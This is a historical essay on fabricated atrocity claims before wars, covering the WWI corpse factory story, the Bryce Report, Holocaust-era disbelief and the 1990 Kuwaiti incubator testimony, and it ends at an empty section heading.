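# Fabricated atrocity evidence before wars: timing, reach and what synthetic media changes

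## What fabricated atrocity evidence is and how its effect on a war can be judged

Fabricated atrocity evidence is testimony, documents, images or staged scenes that present an atrocity as real when it did not happen, or did not happen as shown. Governments and their supporters have used it to argue for starting, joining or continuing a war. The best-known modern case is the testimony of a Kuwaiti girl who told members of the US Congress in October 1990 that Iraqi soldiers had taken babies out of incubators and left them to die. Most of the vocabulary for discussing such claims comes from the 1920s, when writers in Britain and the United States tried to explain how the atrocity stories of the First World War had worked.

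False stories usually circulate beside true ones. Alan Kramer, a historian writing in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, counts 5,521 civilians in Belgium and 906 in France whom the German army executed between August and October 1914. In the same period, Allied propaganda falsely claimed that German soldiers were cutting off children's hands. Anyone who studies either the false story or the executions has to take the other into account.

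A war crime breaks a written rule of international law. *Othering/Atrocity Propaganda*, from 1914-1918-online, defines atrocity more broadly, to include lawful violence that people find monstrous because of its scale or brutality. For example, the German execution of the British nurse Edith Cavell in 1915 complied with the law of war but still caused outrage around the world. A pretext is a reason that a government gives in public for a war it has decided on for other reasons. A government can use a true atrocity as a pretext, and a fabricated atrocity can persuade a leader who believes it happened.

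### Five kinds of claim

An invented claim describes an event that never took place. During the First World War, newspapers reported that Germany ran a factory for processing the corpses of its own soldiers. No such factory existed. *100 years of Fake News* (Clarke, 2017) describes the story as propaganda meant to demonise the Germans and draw China into the war on the Allied side.

In a staged claim, somebody arranges real people or real damage so that a camera or a witness records something false. *Falsehood in War-Time* (Ponsonby, 1928), a British Labour MP's collection of wartime untruths, mentions a Russian film in which German nurses dressed as nuns stab the wounded on a battlefield. The military version is the staged attack, often called a false flag, in which one side carries out or simulates an attack and blames the other, as German forces did on the Polish border in 1939.

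Exaggeration starts from a real event. In late August 1914 German troops burned part of the Belgian university town of Louvain. The British Press Bureau announced that the town was "no more than a heap of ashes", and *The Times* wrote that it had ceased to exist. Ponsonby puts the damage at about an eighth of the town.

Wrongly attributed material is a genuine picture or document with a false caption. In November 1915, the French magazine *Le Miroir* published photographs of victims of a 1905 pogrom in Russia as crimes of the "German hordes" in Poland. In August 1915, the London *Daily Mirror* printed a picture of three German cavalrymen "loaded with gold and silver loot". A Berlin paper had published the same photograph in June 1914, before the war, and the "loot" was cups the officers had won at an army steeplechase.

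Some claims remain disputed because there is no evidence good enough to confirm or refute them. Germany accused the Western Allies of using dum-dum bullets, which expand on impact. A century later, 1914-1918-online still describes their use as possible and little researched.

A person who repeats a claim in any of these categories is not necessarily lying. Horne, in *German Atrocities 1914*, offers three explanations for the stories of that year: the events happened, people imagined that they had happened, or somebody invented them to manipulate opinion. Imagination accounts for many such stories. Ponsonby's catalogue of wartime falsehood includes mistranslation, hysteria, rumour that grows as people repeat it, and bored soldiers writing home about battles they never fought.

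### Why the stories are useful, and to whom

In *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell argued that modern populations resist war so strongly that every war must look like a defence against a murderous aggressor. A government therefore has to prove that the enemy started the war, but such proof is diplomatic and dull. Atrocity stories help because believing that the enemy tortures prisoners makes it easier to believe that they planned the war, and the second belief in turn reinforces the first. Lasswell's working rule for a public that is slow to anger was "if at first they do not enrage, use an atrocity."

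He also described the forms that make atrocity claims convincing. A report on Austro-Hungarian crimes in Serbia presented its findings in statistical tables, with separate columns for women and children, and included photographs of mutilated corpses. Other accounts relied on a single named victim, a neutral witness, a captured enemy diary or a commission of men known for their honesty. The Austro-Hungarian army did commit massive crimes against civilians in Serbia, and an honest investigator would use the same forms to report real crimes, so the format of a claim is almost no help in judging whether it is true.

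Lasswell took a practical view of truth. He thought a propagandist should avoid statements that events are likely to contradict before the political aim has been reached. Contradiction after that point does little harm. Most of the method below follows from this claim about timing, because it means a fabrication only has to last until the aim is reached.

Ponsonby, who wrote as an opponent of the war, gives a different order of events. In his account, a government first decides to fight and then has to present a one-sided case, because it cannot risk admitting that the other side is at all in the right. Lies justify the leaders and keep recruits coming, which he thought mattered more in a country without conscription. Yet he also wrote that if governments told the truth from the outset there would be "no reason and no will for war". These claims imply different effects of exposing a lie.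 Exposure might prevent the fighting if the will for war depends on the lie, but if the government has already decided to fight, exposure would embarrass it without stopping the war. Which claim holds has to be judged case by case, and the answer probably varies between countries.

The answer also depends on the audience. Lasswell warned that the executive can bind a legislature in advance by stirring up its voters. Legislators may also be easily stirred up themselves. The Committee on Public Information, the US government's wartime propaganda office, authorised a statement denouncing the story of a crucified American sergeant, and Senator Poindexter accused the committee of defending the Germans. Senator Lenroot answered that if the story was false, the War Department had a duty to deny it, because soldiers' parents were suffering enough.

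Fabricated atrocity evidence is meant to win the home public's consent, money and volunteers, and to assure allies that they are all fighting the same monstrous enemy. It is also aimed at neutrals, who may become allies. According to Ponsonby, the British government chose Lord Bryce to chair its inquiry into German outrages because he had been a popular ambassador in Washington. Ponsonby also noted that armies spread stories about the maltreatment of prisoners to keep their own soldiers from surrendering.

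Atrocity stories also come from outside the state. Publishers had their own reasons to print them, because the stories sold newspapers and a larger print run raised the price of advertising. In an article on the justification of the war for 1914-1918-online, Jo Fox adds that the public actively helped make and spread the message. She concludes that the campaigns confirmed existing opinions more than they created new ones.

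### The dates that matter

Five dates allow one case to be set beside another.

| Date | What counts | Where mistakes arise |
|---|---|---|
| First claim | The earliest publication that anyone can trace | Rumour may be older, and the version that reached leaders may be later |
| Decision for war | The point at which those with the power to decide commit themselves | Votes and declarations often come afterwards |
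| Start of fighting | The first large-scale use of force by the state in question | Clashes or covert action may precede it |
| First credible doubt | A public challenge from someone with relevant knowledge | General scepticism about propaganda does not qualify |
| Authoritative refutation | A public refutation resting on evidence that others can check | A bare denial by the accused does not qualify |

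The debunking lag is the time from the first claim to the first well-evidenced public refutation, which are the first and last rows of the table. The decision window is the time leaders have, or believe they have, before they must choose whether to use force. Belief matters because a leader who thinks there are two hours left will act on whatever evidence is available by then, even if the real deadline is a week away.

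If the claim first appeared after the decision, it cannot have caused the decision, although it may have helped to sustain the war. If it appeared before the decision but was refuted only afterwards, an earlier refutation might have made a difference. If it was refuted before the decision and still had an effect, either the correction did not reach the people who mattered or they did not want it.

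The date of the decision is the hardest of these to fix, as Britain in 1914 shows. The Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the House of Commons on 3 August that it was free to decide. Ponsonby called this a sham, because the government had guaranteed the naval protection of the French coast the day before and the British and French general staffs had been planning together for years. Grey later maintained that no engagement had bound Parliament. The German army entered Belgium on 4 August, the day Britain declared war, and reports of atrocities there followed within days. On either view, they came too late to bring Britain into the war. The United States stayed neutral until April 1917, so the same reports could influence American opinion for more than two years before it entered.

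Reach is how many people encountered a claim and which decision-makers were among them, whether or not they believed it. The Committee on Public Information reported 75 million booklets circulated in the United States and 755,190 short speeches by volunteers. Those figures cover all its themes and measure output, not how many people were convinced. The committee was also created only when the country entered the war, so all of its work came after *d*. A story that one undecided minister hears in private can matter more than one that millions read after the troops have left.

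An episode in Ponsonby's book shows that even a quick correction may not reach as many people as the false story did. On 28 February 1915 a Baptist minister from Sheffield told a congregation near Warrington about a Belgian girl in his city whom German soldiers had mutilated. Someone asked for details, and the minister, who had believed the story, wrote to the Belgian consul. The consul replied on 11 March that he had looked into a number of such reports and had "not found a particle of truth in one of them". The minister then wrote a retraction for his old church to hear the following Sunday. The correction was honest and, by wartime standards, very quick, but Ponsonby still feared that the first congregation had spread the story further than the denial could follow.

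### Testing whether a claim mattered

The first question is whether leaders had already decided on war before the fabricated evidence appeared. Dates and documents are enough to answer this, and the answer often shows whether the evidence could have influenced the decision, as it does for the Belgian atrocity stories and Britain's entry into the First World War.

If the decision was still open, the next step is to check whether opinion or votes moved after the claim appeared. The best evidence is polls and roll calls from before and after, but for older wars there are no polls. Even polls can't rule out the influence of other events at the time. Britain, for example, published the Bryce inquiry's report in May 1915, the same month a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* with American passengers on board, and only weeks after German forces had used poison gas at Ypres. Nobody can cleanly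 separate the effect of the report's false stories from the effects of its true ones and of the sinking.

Another test is what decision-makers relied on in private. A speech shows that a politician thought a story would be useful. Minutes, diaries and intelligence assessments are better evidence of what moved the speaker. If a claim appears often in speeches but not in private papers, it was probably used to win support and did not drive the decision. Memoirs are weaker evidence because politicians have had time to tidy up their reasons. In his memoir, Grey puts British interests first, saying that if war came, Britain should not stand aside while France fought alone in the west.

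The last question is whether the remaining reasons would have been enough without the claim. The answer can only be a judgement, and it depends on how close the decision was, because a claim that shifts a handful of legislators could decide a close vote but not a lopsided one.

Large claims about the power of propaganda call for a good deal of caution. Lasswell, who took propaganda very seriously, conceded that its precise effect was "largely a matter of surmise" and observed that defeated countries exaggerate it, because losing to lies is less shameful than losing to an army. Fox also rejects the idea that propaganda worked like a silver bullet. A fabrication that fails this test for the outbreak of a war can still do harm later. 1914-1918-online's *Othering/Atrocity Propaganda* (2014) links the mixture of real transgressions and excessive propaganda to the difficulty of making peace in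 people's minds after 1918.

### What it takes to call a claim fabricated

Popular lists of "fabricated atrocities" often include crimes that did happen. The first debunkers made the same mistake. Ponsonby reprinted a declaration by five American correspondents who had spent two weeks with the German army in Belgium and called the stories of German cruelty untrue "from what we have been able to observe". They may well have reported honestly what they saw along their route, but the same army was shooting thousands of civilians elsewhere in Belgium.

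The lawyer Clarence Darrow tested one story more soundly. History News Network recounts that he offered $1,000 to anyone who could produce a Belgian or French boy whose hands a German soldier had cut off, and nobody came forward. That is strong evidence against the story of severed hands, but it has no bearing on the reports of executions. After the war, most historians nevertheless dismissed nearly everything in the Bryce report, and later scholars had to separate the true parts from the false.

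Evidence should be called fabricated only when there is positive evidence that the event did not happen, or did not happen as shown, such as the original of a recaptioned photograph, a confession, records that place the supposed witness elsewhere, or the findings of an investigation with real access to the place and the people. A claim that nobody has confirmed is only unverified. Refuting one story does not settle whether related stories are true.

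A refutation needs the same scrutiny as the claim it answers. Ponsonby quotes a report that German soldiers in the village of Sempst had raped and killed the daughter of a carter named David Tordens in front of him. He counters it with a statement that the mayor and two others swore in April 1915, under German occupation, that nobody of that name had lived there. That detail could be checked, so it carries some weight. They also swore that no woman or young child had died by violence in the village during the war, which deserves less weight than Ponsonby gave it.

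Who fabricated a story is a separate question from whether it is false. Historians knew for decades that the corpse factory story was fiction but could not prove who had started it. Only fabrications that someone has exposed are available for study.

### Synthetic media and the liar's dividend

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that falsely shows what a real person said or did, or what happened at a real event. Ponsonby thought that faked photographs got "a much better start" than written claims because nobody thought to question a snapshot. The forgers of 1915 mostly had to find a real picture and change its caption, so a critic who found the original could expose the fake, but a generated image may have no original. Fakes also help the guilty, who can dismiss real evidence as fabricated, a benefit now known as the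 liar's dividend. Before the tactic had that name, Lasswell called a public suspicion that all bad news is enemy propaganda "a mighty weapon", and described how German authorities disparaged the panel investigating the Belgian atrocities before its findings came out. German schoolchildren practised their handwriting on a sentence that called the Reuters news agency a fabricator of war lies.

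## German crimes in Belgium and the corpse factory story, 1914 to 1925

In 1914 the German army killed 6,427 civilians in Belgium and France, including women and children, and destroyed nearly 20,000 houses. Die Zeit (2004) takes the death toll from the historians John Horne and Alan Kramer. Soldiers killed ten or more people in 129 incidents, according to 1914-1918-online's *Atrocities*, and they almost always acted under officers' command.

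The worst killings took place in the Belgian town of Dinant on 23 August. German soldiers entering the suburb of Les Rivages arrested a large group of inhabitants, and then French troops opened fire from across the Meuse. A battalion commander, Major Schlick, ordered his men to shoot the captives, although the soldiers had been guarding them and knew they could not have fired. Seventy-seven people died there, most of them women and children. Near the town centre, Captain Walter von Loeben had men and youths separated from their families and shot, and 137 died. Altogether, German troops killed 674 people in Dinant, a tenth of its population.

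The German army had trained its soldiers to expect attacks by francs-tireurs, civilians who fired on troops from hiding, and to punish them ruthlessly. Infantry weapons had a range of 1,500 metres, so men under fire often couldn't see who was shooting and blamed the nearest villagers, though almost no civilians fired. The franc-tireur was an atrocity story too, told by German soldiers about Belgians, and it led directly to thousands of deaths. It fits Horne's "imagined" category because many of the officers who ordered the reprisals believed it. The German government kept to the story throughout the war, and in May 1915 it published a White Book accusing the Belgians of starting an illegal people's war.

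Other armies behaved as badly and drew less attention. Russian troops deliberately killed 1,491 German civilians in East Prussia, which had a much smaller population than Belgium. According to one contemporary figure, the Austro-Hungarian army executed at least 11,500 Serbian civilians without trial between 1914 and 1918.

### The inventions and the Bryce Report

Allied newspapers, postcards and posters mixed these crimes with invented ones. Besides the tale of the severed hands, there were stories that German soldiers had crucified a Canadian and that German aircraft had dropped poisoned sweets and exploding crayons for French children. Another story, about a patrol that shot dead a seven-year-old boy for pointing a wooden gun at them, seems to have come from an earlier war.

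Historians disagree about where such stories originated. Adrian Gregory argues that most began as rumour, and that the public misled the press more often than the reverse. Neander (2013), in *The German Corpse Factory*, partly agrees but describes a loop. An editor who printed a rumour made it respectable. Readers then repeated it with more confidence, other papers copied it, and readers' letters supplied the next article. On this account, even an editor who invents nothing matters a great deal, because he decides whether the loop starts and how long it runs.

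British officials began collecting statements from Belgian refugees in mid-September 1914, and in December the government appointed Lord Bryce's committee to assess them. The committee worked from unsworn statements taken by others, many of them hearsay, and from translated extracts from diaries found on dead German soldiers. It questioned no witnesses in person. Gregory thinks Bryce "knew in his heart" that much of the detail was unreliable, though a claim about his private thoughts is hard to check.

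The report came out on 12 May 1915. The War Propaganda Bureau, a British government agency based at Wellington House in London, distributed it in thirty languages. In Britain it cost a penny, the price of a daily paper. The bureau shipped 41,000 copies to the United States, where Macmillan also reprinted it. Five days before publication, the sinking of the *Lusitania* had killed 1,198 people, including 128 Americans, of the 1,959 aboard. Historians still argue over whether the report's timing was deliberate. American editors linked the two at once, and on 13 May the *New York Tribune* told readers they must see Louvain with the *Lusitania* in the background.

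Charles Masterman, who ran the bureau, wrote to Bryce that the report had "swept America". Masterman was praising his own campaign to a colleague, so the letter is weak evidence of what Americans believed, but the press coverage was certainly heavy. Many papers gave much of their space to the sexual crimes and cruelty to children described in the appendix of witness statements, so readers saw a good deal of the report's least reliable material.

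The method was bad and some of the contents were false, but the main charge was true. 1914-1918-online concludes that most of the official Allied reports correctly described the nature and rough extent of the violence. Even if someone had refuted the stories of severed hands in the summer of 1915, the case against the German army would have stood.

### How a carcass plant became a corpse factory

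The corpse factory story was false, but it drew on a real industry. The British blockade had left Germany short of fat, so the Germans recovered what they could from dead animals in plants called *Kadaververwertungsanstalten* (carcass utilisation establishments), which produced industrial fat, animal feed and fertiliser. The occupation authorities brought the system to Belgium in October 1915. They kept the public out of the plants, and local people began to wonder what went on inside. German soldiers also jokingly called their pale margarine *Leichenfett*, or corpse fat. Neander thinks that prisoners captured on the Somme in 1916 carried the joke to Britain, where people took it literally.

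In May 1915 Albert Oppenheim, an American businessman who represented a maker of explosives for oil wells, accidentally added to the rumours at a trade meeting in Chicago. He said that glycerine was running out and that he saw no way to produce more "unless we can make use of the bodies of the horses and men" killed in battle. Newspapers in several countries repeated his remark. By April 1916 an Australian labour paper had combined it with a rumour that the Germans at Verdun were already doing this, and by June this version was in print in the United States.

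Early in 1917 newspapers began to add names and places to the story. At the end of February the *North-China Daily News*, an English-language paper in Shanghai, reported that the German envoy Admiral von Hintze had boasted to a Chinese leader about extracting glycerine from dead soldiers. On 10 March Lucien Chassaigne of the Paris daily *Le Journal* presented a job advertisement for a manager at a carcass plant in Alsace as proof. He also cited an unnamed American consul who had recently left Germany. The French word *cadavre* can mean a human corpse, and Chassaigne read it that way, though he came from Alsace and very probably knew what the plant did. Later in March, Belgian exile papers described a factory near Gerolstein in western Germany where the Germans supposedly turned their own dead into oil, with details of its trains, boilers and staff of soldiers.

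The story's last source was a genuine German article. On 10 April the *Berliner Lokal-Anzeiger* printed a long report by its war correspondent Karl Rosner on the front north of Reims. In a few lines Rosner mentioned a smell like boiling glue and said he was passing the army group's *Kadaververwertungsanstalt*. He wrote that the plant turned the fat into lubricating oil and milled everything else into powder for pig feed and fertiliser. He did not say what kind of bodies it processed, because in German *Kadaver* in this setting means a dead animal. Egon Kalkschmidt, who seems to have been travelling with him, described the same plant in the *Frankfurter Zeitung* on 12 April and specified horses and slaughterhouse waste.

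Two journalists who had spent years in Berlin, Frederic William Wile of the *Daily Mail* and J. E. Mackenzie of *The Times*, found Rosner's lines. On 16 April both papers, which belonged to Lord Northcliffe, printed them in English, translating *Kadaver* as "corpse". *The Times* also translated *Leim* (glue) as "lime", which suggested burials, whereas glue might have made readers think of old horses. The next day both papers ran a much longer version that began with Rosner's mistranslated lines, followed by the Belgian description and then the claim attributed to the American consul. Each part seemed to confirm the others, although Rosner had been writing about animals, the Belgian account was anonymous, and no American consul ever came forward.

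Neander calls the translation a deliberate falsification. His best evidence is that both men knew German well and never corrected the mistake. He concedes that Kalkschmidt's article may not have reached them before they went to press. They may therefore have made an honest error on 16 April, especially as they had already heard the rumours, but it is hard to believe they were still mistaken once Kalkschmidt's article had arrived in London.

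### Official use of the story

People close to the British government spread the story, but the government did not write it. The general manager of the Reuters news agency, Roderick Jones, also headed the news division of the Department of Information, the government's new propaganda office. Reuters sent the long version abroad the day it appeared. By 19 April newspapers had printed it in Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Italy, Malaya, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Portugal and the United States. Neander infers that the department approved sending it abroad, which is likely, though he cites no written order. Postwar memoirs describe a split inside the department. Masterman and John Buchan, the novelist who ran the department, doubted the story, while the newspaper editor Robert Donald wanted to use it.

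Ministers avoided vouching for the corpse factory story. Lord Robert Cecil told the House of Commons on 30 April that he had no official information, but that there was nothing incredible in the charge. His noncommittal answer still made headlines in several countries. Wellington House went further, producing a pamphlet on the "corpse-conversion factory" and having it translated.

People who already believed the story kept finding what seemed to be evidence for it. In May *The Times* published a captured German army order about the delivery of *Kadaver*, and in June papers reported that Welsh troops had found German bodies tied in bundles. Later, an Australian shell hit a field kitchen at an entrance to the St Quentin Canal tunnel while German soldiers were queuing for food. When Australian troops captured the entrance in 1918, they found human remains in and around large cooking pots and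 concluded that they had discovered the factory. Their general, Sir Talbot Hobbs, investigated that October. Seven years later he was still telling newspapers that the claim was unfounded, and veterans who had seen the place were still contradicting him.

### Eight years to an admission

The first credible doubt came on 11 March 1917, before the story had reached its final form, when the French geographer Jean Brunhes attacked Chassaigne's article of the previous day in *L'Œuvre*. The German government issued a short denial on 20 April and a longer one a week later, which traced the story to the Belgian exile press and to France and explained the mistranslation. *The Times* printed the first denial on 23 April, called it "definitely and deliberately untrue", and argued that *Kadaver* could also mean a human corpse. The word does have that sense in anatomy, which made the argument somewhat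 plausible.

Testing the German denial meant looking up the word and checking Kalkschmidt's article, which few people in Britain could do. Wartime regulations made it a crime to possess enemy newspapers, except for people who needed them for work, such as the journalists who had printed the story. Doubters elsewhere in the British Empire also risked being called disloyal, and some feared prosecution.

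After the war, people who had been there began to speak about the story. The war correspondent Philip Gibbs dismissed it in 1920, and the writer C. E. Montague described the shelled kitchen in a 1922 book. An indiscretion by Brigadier-General John Charteris, who had headed British army intelligence in France, led to the official admission. *The New York Times* reported him as saying at a dinner in New York on 19 October 1925 that he had started the story by switching the captions on captured photographs. Charteris denied this on his return to Britain. His reported boast doesn't fit well with the trail of rumours, advertisement and mistranslation, which explains most of the story without a single inventor.

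The timing was awkward for the British government, which was about to sign the Locarno treaty with Germany. On 24 November the Secretary of State for War told Parliament that the army order, the Berlin article and the Belgian reports had together seemed convincing to the War Office. On 2 December the Foreign Secretary, Austen Chamberlain, said that the German Chancellor had authorised him to declare that the story had never had any foundation, and that the British government accepted the denial.

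Chamberlain's statement came eight years and seven months after the London publication, which itself came almost two months after the Shanghai report. He produced no new evidence. He accepted a denial that Germany had first made within days of the story's appearance, so most of the delay was political and had very little to do with the difficulty of establishing the facts. The first refutation that an informed outsider could have checked came about ten days after the London publication.

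### Whether the stories moved anyone to war

The stories appeared too late to bring Britain into the war, so at most they helped to keep it going. Badsey (2014), in *Propaganda*, finds that the most effective propaganda in each country was aimed at its own people and rested on views they already held. The corpse factory story suited this kind of propaganda in April 1917, when British troops were taking heavy losses at Arras, the French army was close to mutiny and submarines were cutting into food supplies.

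Australia offers a rough test of such a story's effect, because it still relied on volunteers and enlistment had fallen sharply. During his election campaign in April 1917, the Prime Minister, William Hughes, read audiences an account of the corpse factories and told them that a nation capable of this had lost its right to exist in the civilised world. Neander found about 240 articles on the story in Australian and New Zealand papers between that month and the end of the war. Hughes won the election in May, but in December Australian voters rejected conscription for the second time, despite the heavy coverage. Many things influenced both votes.

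The corpse factory story can't have caused the United States to enter the war, because Congress declared war on 6 April 1917, eleven days before the long version appeared in London. The Bryce Report is a more plausible cause, since it reached Americans almost two years earlier. But President Wilson stayed neutral after both the report and the sinking of the *Lusitania*, and in November 1916 he won re-election as the man who had kept the country out of the war.

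German policy changed in early 1917. Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February, and the United States broke off relations two days later. On 1 March American newspapers published the Zimmermann telegram, in which the German foreign minister proposed an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the war. When Wilson asked Congress for war on 2 April, he based his case on the submarine campaign and cited the telegram. The Senate voted 82 to 6 and the House 373 to 50, so a few misled legislators could not have changed the result.

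The Bryce Report may have had a slower effect, by making Americans readier to believe the worst of Germany, but real German crimes also turned American opinion against Germany. In late 1916 the German army deported 58,432 Belgians to Germany for forced labour, and the Belgian government in exile made sure Americans heard about it. Exposing the report's false passages earlier would probably have embarrassed the British but not kept the United States out of the war.

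China is the one country where the corpse factory story came early enough to affect the decision to go to war. The Shanghai report appeared about two weeks before China broke off relations with Germany on 14 March 1917, and China declared war on 14 August. Neander regards the report as a trial run by British propagandists, but the evidence that it influenced China is weaker than the evidence that someone meant it to. It appeared in an English-language paper, and Neander could not read the Chinese press, so he has no evidence of how Chinese readers or ministers reacted. The Chinese government also had stronger reasons to act. Washington had urged neutral countries to break with Germany over its submarine attacks, and in February a submarine had sunk the French ship *Athos*, killing several hundred Chinese labourers. Chinese leaders also wanted a seat at the peace conference, where they hoped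 to recover the former German concession in Shandong.

The *Daily Mail* also suggested on 18 April that Turks would revolt if they learned that the Germans were feeding their fallen soldiers to pigs. Neander finds no sign that the story affected relations between Germany and the Ottoman Empire.

### Disbelief in the reports of the Holocaust

The corpse factory story did more demonstrable harm after its exposure than before. On 6 December 1925 the *Times-Dispatch* of Richmond, Virginia, wrote that such admissions of lying by trusted governments "will not soon be forgotten". Many readers came to doubt the true reports along with the false ones. The German Foreign Office encouraged this doubt through a War Guilt Department, which promoted publications denying or minimising the crimes of 1914 and, according to some historians, bribed foreign journalists and scholars. Exposed fakes helped the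 department discredit true reports, much as AI fakes later helped people dismiss real footage of the Iran wars.

In early September 1942 Recha Sternbuch, who worked for a Jewish rescue organisation in Switzerland, sent a cable to New York through Polish diplomats. She reported that the Germans had murdered about a hundred thousand Jews from Warsaw and were making soap and fertiliser from the bodies. The mass murder was real, but the soap and fertiliser factories did not exist, and the claim reminded older officials of the corpse factory story from the First World War.

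Several of those officials made this connection in writing. Paul Squire, the American consul in Geneva, wrote that month that reports from Poland contained stories "obviously left over from the horror tales of the last war". In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired the British Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote that the reports reminded him of the corpse factory story, which he called "a grotesque lie". Both men were writing for colleagues rather than the public, and their jobs included judging such information.

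Neander concludes that there "can be no doubt" that the soap stories undermined the reports and delayed action that might have saved many lives. His claim that they undermined the reports is well supported, but the rest is his judgement. The documents he quotes show officials remembering the old lie, but not rejecting any particular rescue plan because of it. The Allied governments publicly condemned the extermination of the Jews on 17 December 1942, little more than three months after the cable and eight months before Cavendish-Bentinck wrote his note. Their failures after that date also had other causes, including immigration limits and the priority they gave to winning the war.

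Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, may have remembered the corpse factory story and still leaned towards believing the new report. After reading the cable, he is supposed to have written in his diary that the horror was "a good deal more likely to be true" than in the last war. Neander took the entry from the website of David Irving, a Holocaust denier, so it needs checking against the diary itself.

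Some of the doubt was also correct, because the soap factories did not exist, but doubters were wrong to let one false detail discredit the reports of murder that came with it. Rabbi Stephen Wise, who led the American Jewish Congress, made the false detail harder to separate from the murders in November 1942, when he told reporters that the State Department had confirmed the use of bodies for soap and fertiliser. In September 1944, after Soviet forces had captured the Majdanek camp and news of it had gone around the world, the American magazine *The Christian Century* was still doubtful, and found the parallel with the corpse factory story "too striking to be overlooked".

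## The Kuwaiti incubator story, 1990 to 1992

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and occupied it for nearly seven months. Iraqi forces killed hundreds of people without trial and detained more than ten thousand, according to the human rights group Middle East Watch in *Kuwait's "Stolen" Incubators* (1992). They also looted the country's hospitals. Alongside these real crimes, a false story spread that they had taken babies from incubators. Americans heard this story for four months before Congress voted on going to war in 1991, whereas the corpse factory story reached its final form only after Congress had declared war in 1917.

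### The story before the testimony

The incubator story was at least five weeks old when a Kuwaiti girl testified in Washington on 10 October 1990, which is where most retellings begin. In late August a European diplomat smuggled a letter from a senior Kuwaiti health official out of the country. Exiles in London who had read it told reporters that the Iraqis were closing hospital units and hauling equipment to Baghdad, including 22 infant incubators. On 5 September Kuwait's health minister, in exile in Saudi Arabia, said that the looting had killed 22 premature babies. The matching numbers suggest that somebody turned a count of stolen equipment into a count of deaths, but there is no direct evidence of this.

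Also on 5 September, Kuwait's ambassador to the United Nations wrote to the Secretary-General that the removal of incubators had killed all the babies under treatment. News agencies carried the claim within two days, and evacuees and released hostages soon repeated versions of it. *The Washington Post* ran a more careful report on 10 September, under a headline about an "old-fashioned war of propaganda". It said it could not verify the accusations because Iraq was keeping outsiders away.

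The story also reached President George H. W. Bush before Nayirah testified. The Emir of Kuwait told him about babies and incubators when they met in Washington on 28 September. Bush repeated the story at a news conference on 9 October, adding that he didn't know "how many of these tales can be authenticated". By then the Senate had already taken up a resolution supporting his handling of the crisis, on 2 October (Congressional Record, 1990).

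### How Nayirah's testimony reached the public

Within weeks of the invasion, Citizens for a Free Kuwait opened in Washington. In a documentary excerpt broadcast by Democracy Now! (2003), the retired *Washington Post* reporter Arthur Rowse called it "purely a public relations organization" with only one or two American members. The Kuwaiti government provided about 95 per cent of the group's money, according to its filings with the US Justice Department. The group hired Hill and Knowlton, one of the largest public relations firms in the United States, for a fee of $5.6 million between August and December 1990, according to press reports. Seventy-five employees worked on the account, including Craig Fuller, who had been Bush's chief of staff when Bush was vice president.

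The firm paid for research into which messages would persuade Americans. According to the Middle East Research and Information Project (MERIP), the firm monitored focus groups' reactions to various horror stories and "apparently concluded" that the incubator story would arouse the strongest emotions. The research explains why the firm promoted this story over others, but it is not evidence that the firm invented the story, because Kuwaiti officials had been telling it since early September. Middle East Watch calls the story's origins "obscure" and leaves open whether the people who spread it believed it.

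On 10 October the Congressional Human Rights Caucus, an informal group of members of Congress, held a hearing on Iraqi abuses. The last witness was a 15-year-old who gave her name only as Nayirah. She testified that she had volunteered at al-Addan hospital, south of Kuwait City, in the second week after the invasion, and had seen armed Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators, remove the incubators and leave the babies "on the cold floor to die". The written version of her testimony that Hill and Knowlton handed out put the number of babies at 15, a number she did not give aloud. Representative John Porter, the caucus's co-chairman, said that in eight years on the caucus he had never heard of such "brutality and inhumanity and sadism".

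Nayirah was the daughter of Saud Nasser al-Sabah, Kuwait's ambassador to the United States and a member of its ruling family. The other chairman, Representative Tom Lantos, knew this and did not tell the audience. He later said her father had asked him to conceal her name to protect her family and friends in Kuwait. The request was reasonable because Iraqi secret police were hunting members of the family. But Lantos could have told the audience that she had close ties to the Kuwaiti government without naming her.

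Hill and Knowlton filmed the hearing and made a video news release, a ready-made report that television stations could broadcast for free. It went to a distributor serving about 700 American stations. That evening ABC's *Nightline* and NBC's *Nightly News* showed parts of the testimony, and estimates of their combined audience range from 35 million to 53 million. According to Stauber and Rampton, critics of the public relations industry, the firm made dozens of such releases for Kuwait, and the stations that used them rarely told viewers who had supplied the footage. A viewer who saw the story on several channels could easily have thought several news organisations had confirmed it.

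### Rising death tolls

In November and December, doctors gave the story fresh support. On 27 November the UN Security Council held a rare public session on human rights in Kuwait. Hill and Knowlton organised the Kuwaiti side. A man who introduced himself as a surgeon said he had supervised the burial of 120 newborn babies and had himself buried 40 "that had been taken from their incubators". He was Ibrahim Bahbahani, an orthodontist, and the Kuwaiti ambassador had presented him under another name. Two days later the Council passed Resolution 678, which authorised force unless Iraq left Kuwait by 15 January 1991.

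On 19 December the human rights organisation Amnesty International endorsed the story in a report on the occupation, putting the number of deaths at over 300. Many people found this the most persuasive support yet, because Amnesty had no stake in a war. Its source for the number was an unnamed doctor from the Red Crescent, the local equivalent of the Red Cross. Middle East Watch identified him as Abdel-Rahman al-Sumait, a senior figure in the society, and interviewed him that month. He denied having given the number.

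| Date | Who made the claim | Babies | What the claim rested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 1990 | Kuwaiti health minister in exile | 22 dead | Reports from inside Kuwait |
| 28 September 1990 | Kuwaiti planning minister | 12 dead | No source given |
| 11 November 1990 | Ali al-Huwail, neurosurgeon | 60 to 70 dead | No first-hand knowledge; he said 92 in January |
| 27 November 1990 | Ibrahim Bahbahani, orthodontist | 120 buried | Burials; nobody had examined the bodies |
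| 19 December 1990 | Amnesty International | 312 dead | A doctor who denied giving the figure |
| January 1992 | Abdalla al-Hammadi, neurologist | About 38 dead | A conversation with a hospital director |

Independent witnesses to the same event don't usually disagree by a factor of 26. Bahbahani, al-Huwail and al-Sumait all worked for the Kuwaiti government, and none specialised in newborn care. Each said he had helped to bury babies, which may well be true, but none had seen a soldier take a baby out of an incubator.

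### How Bush used the story

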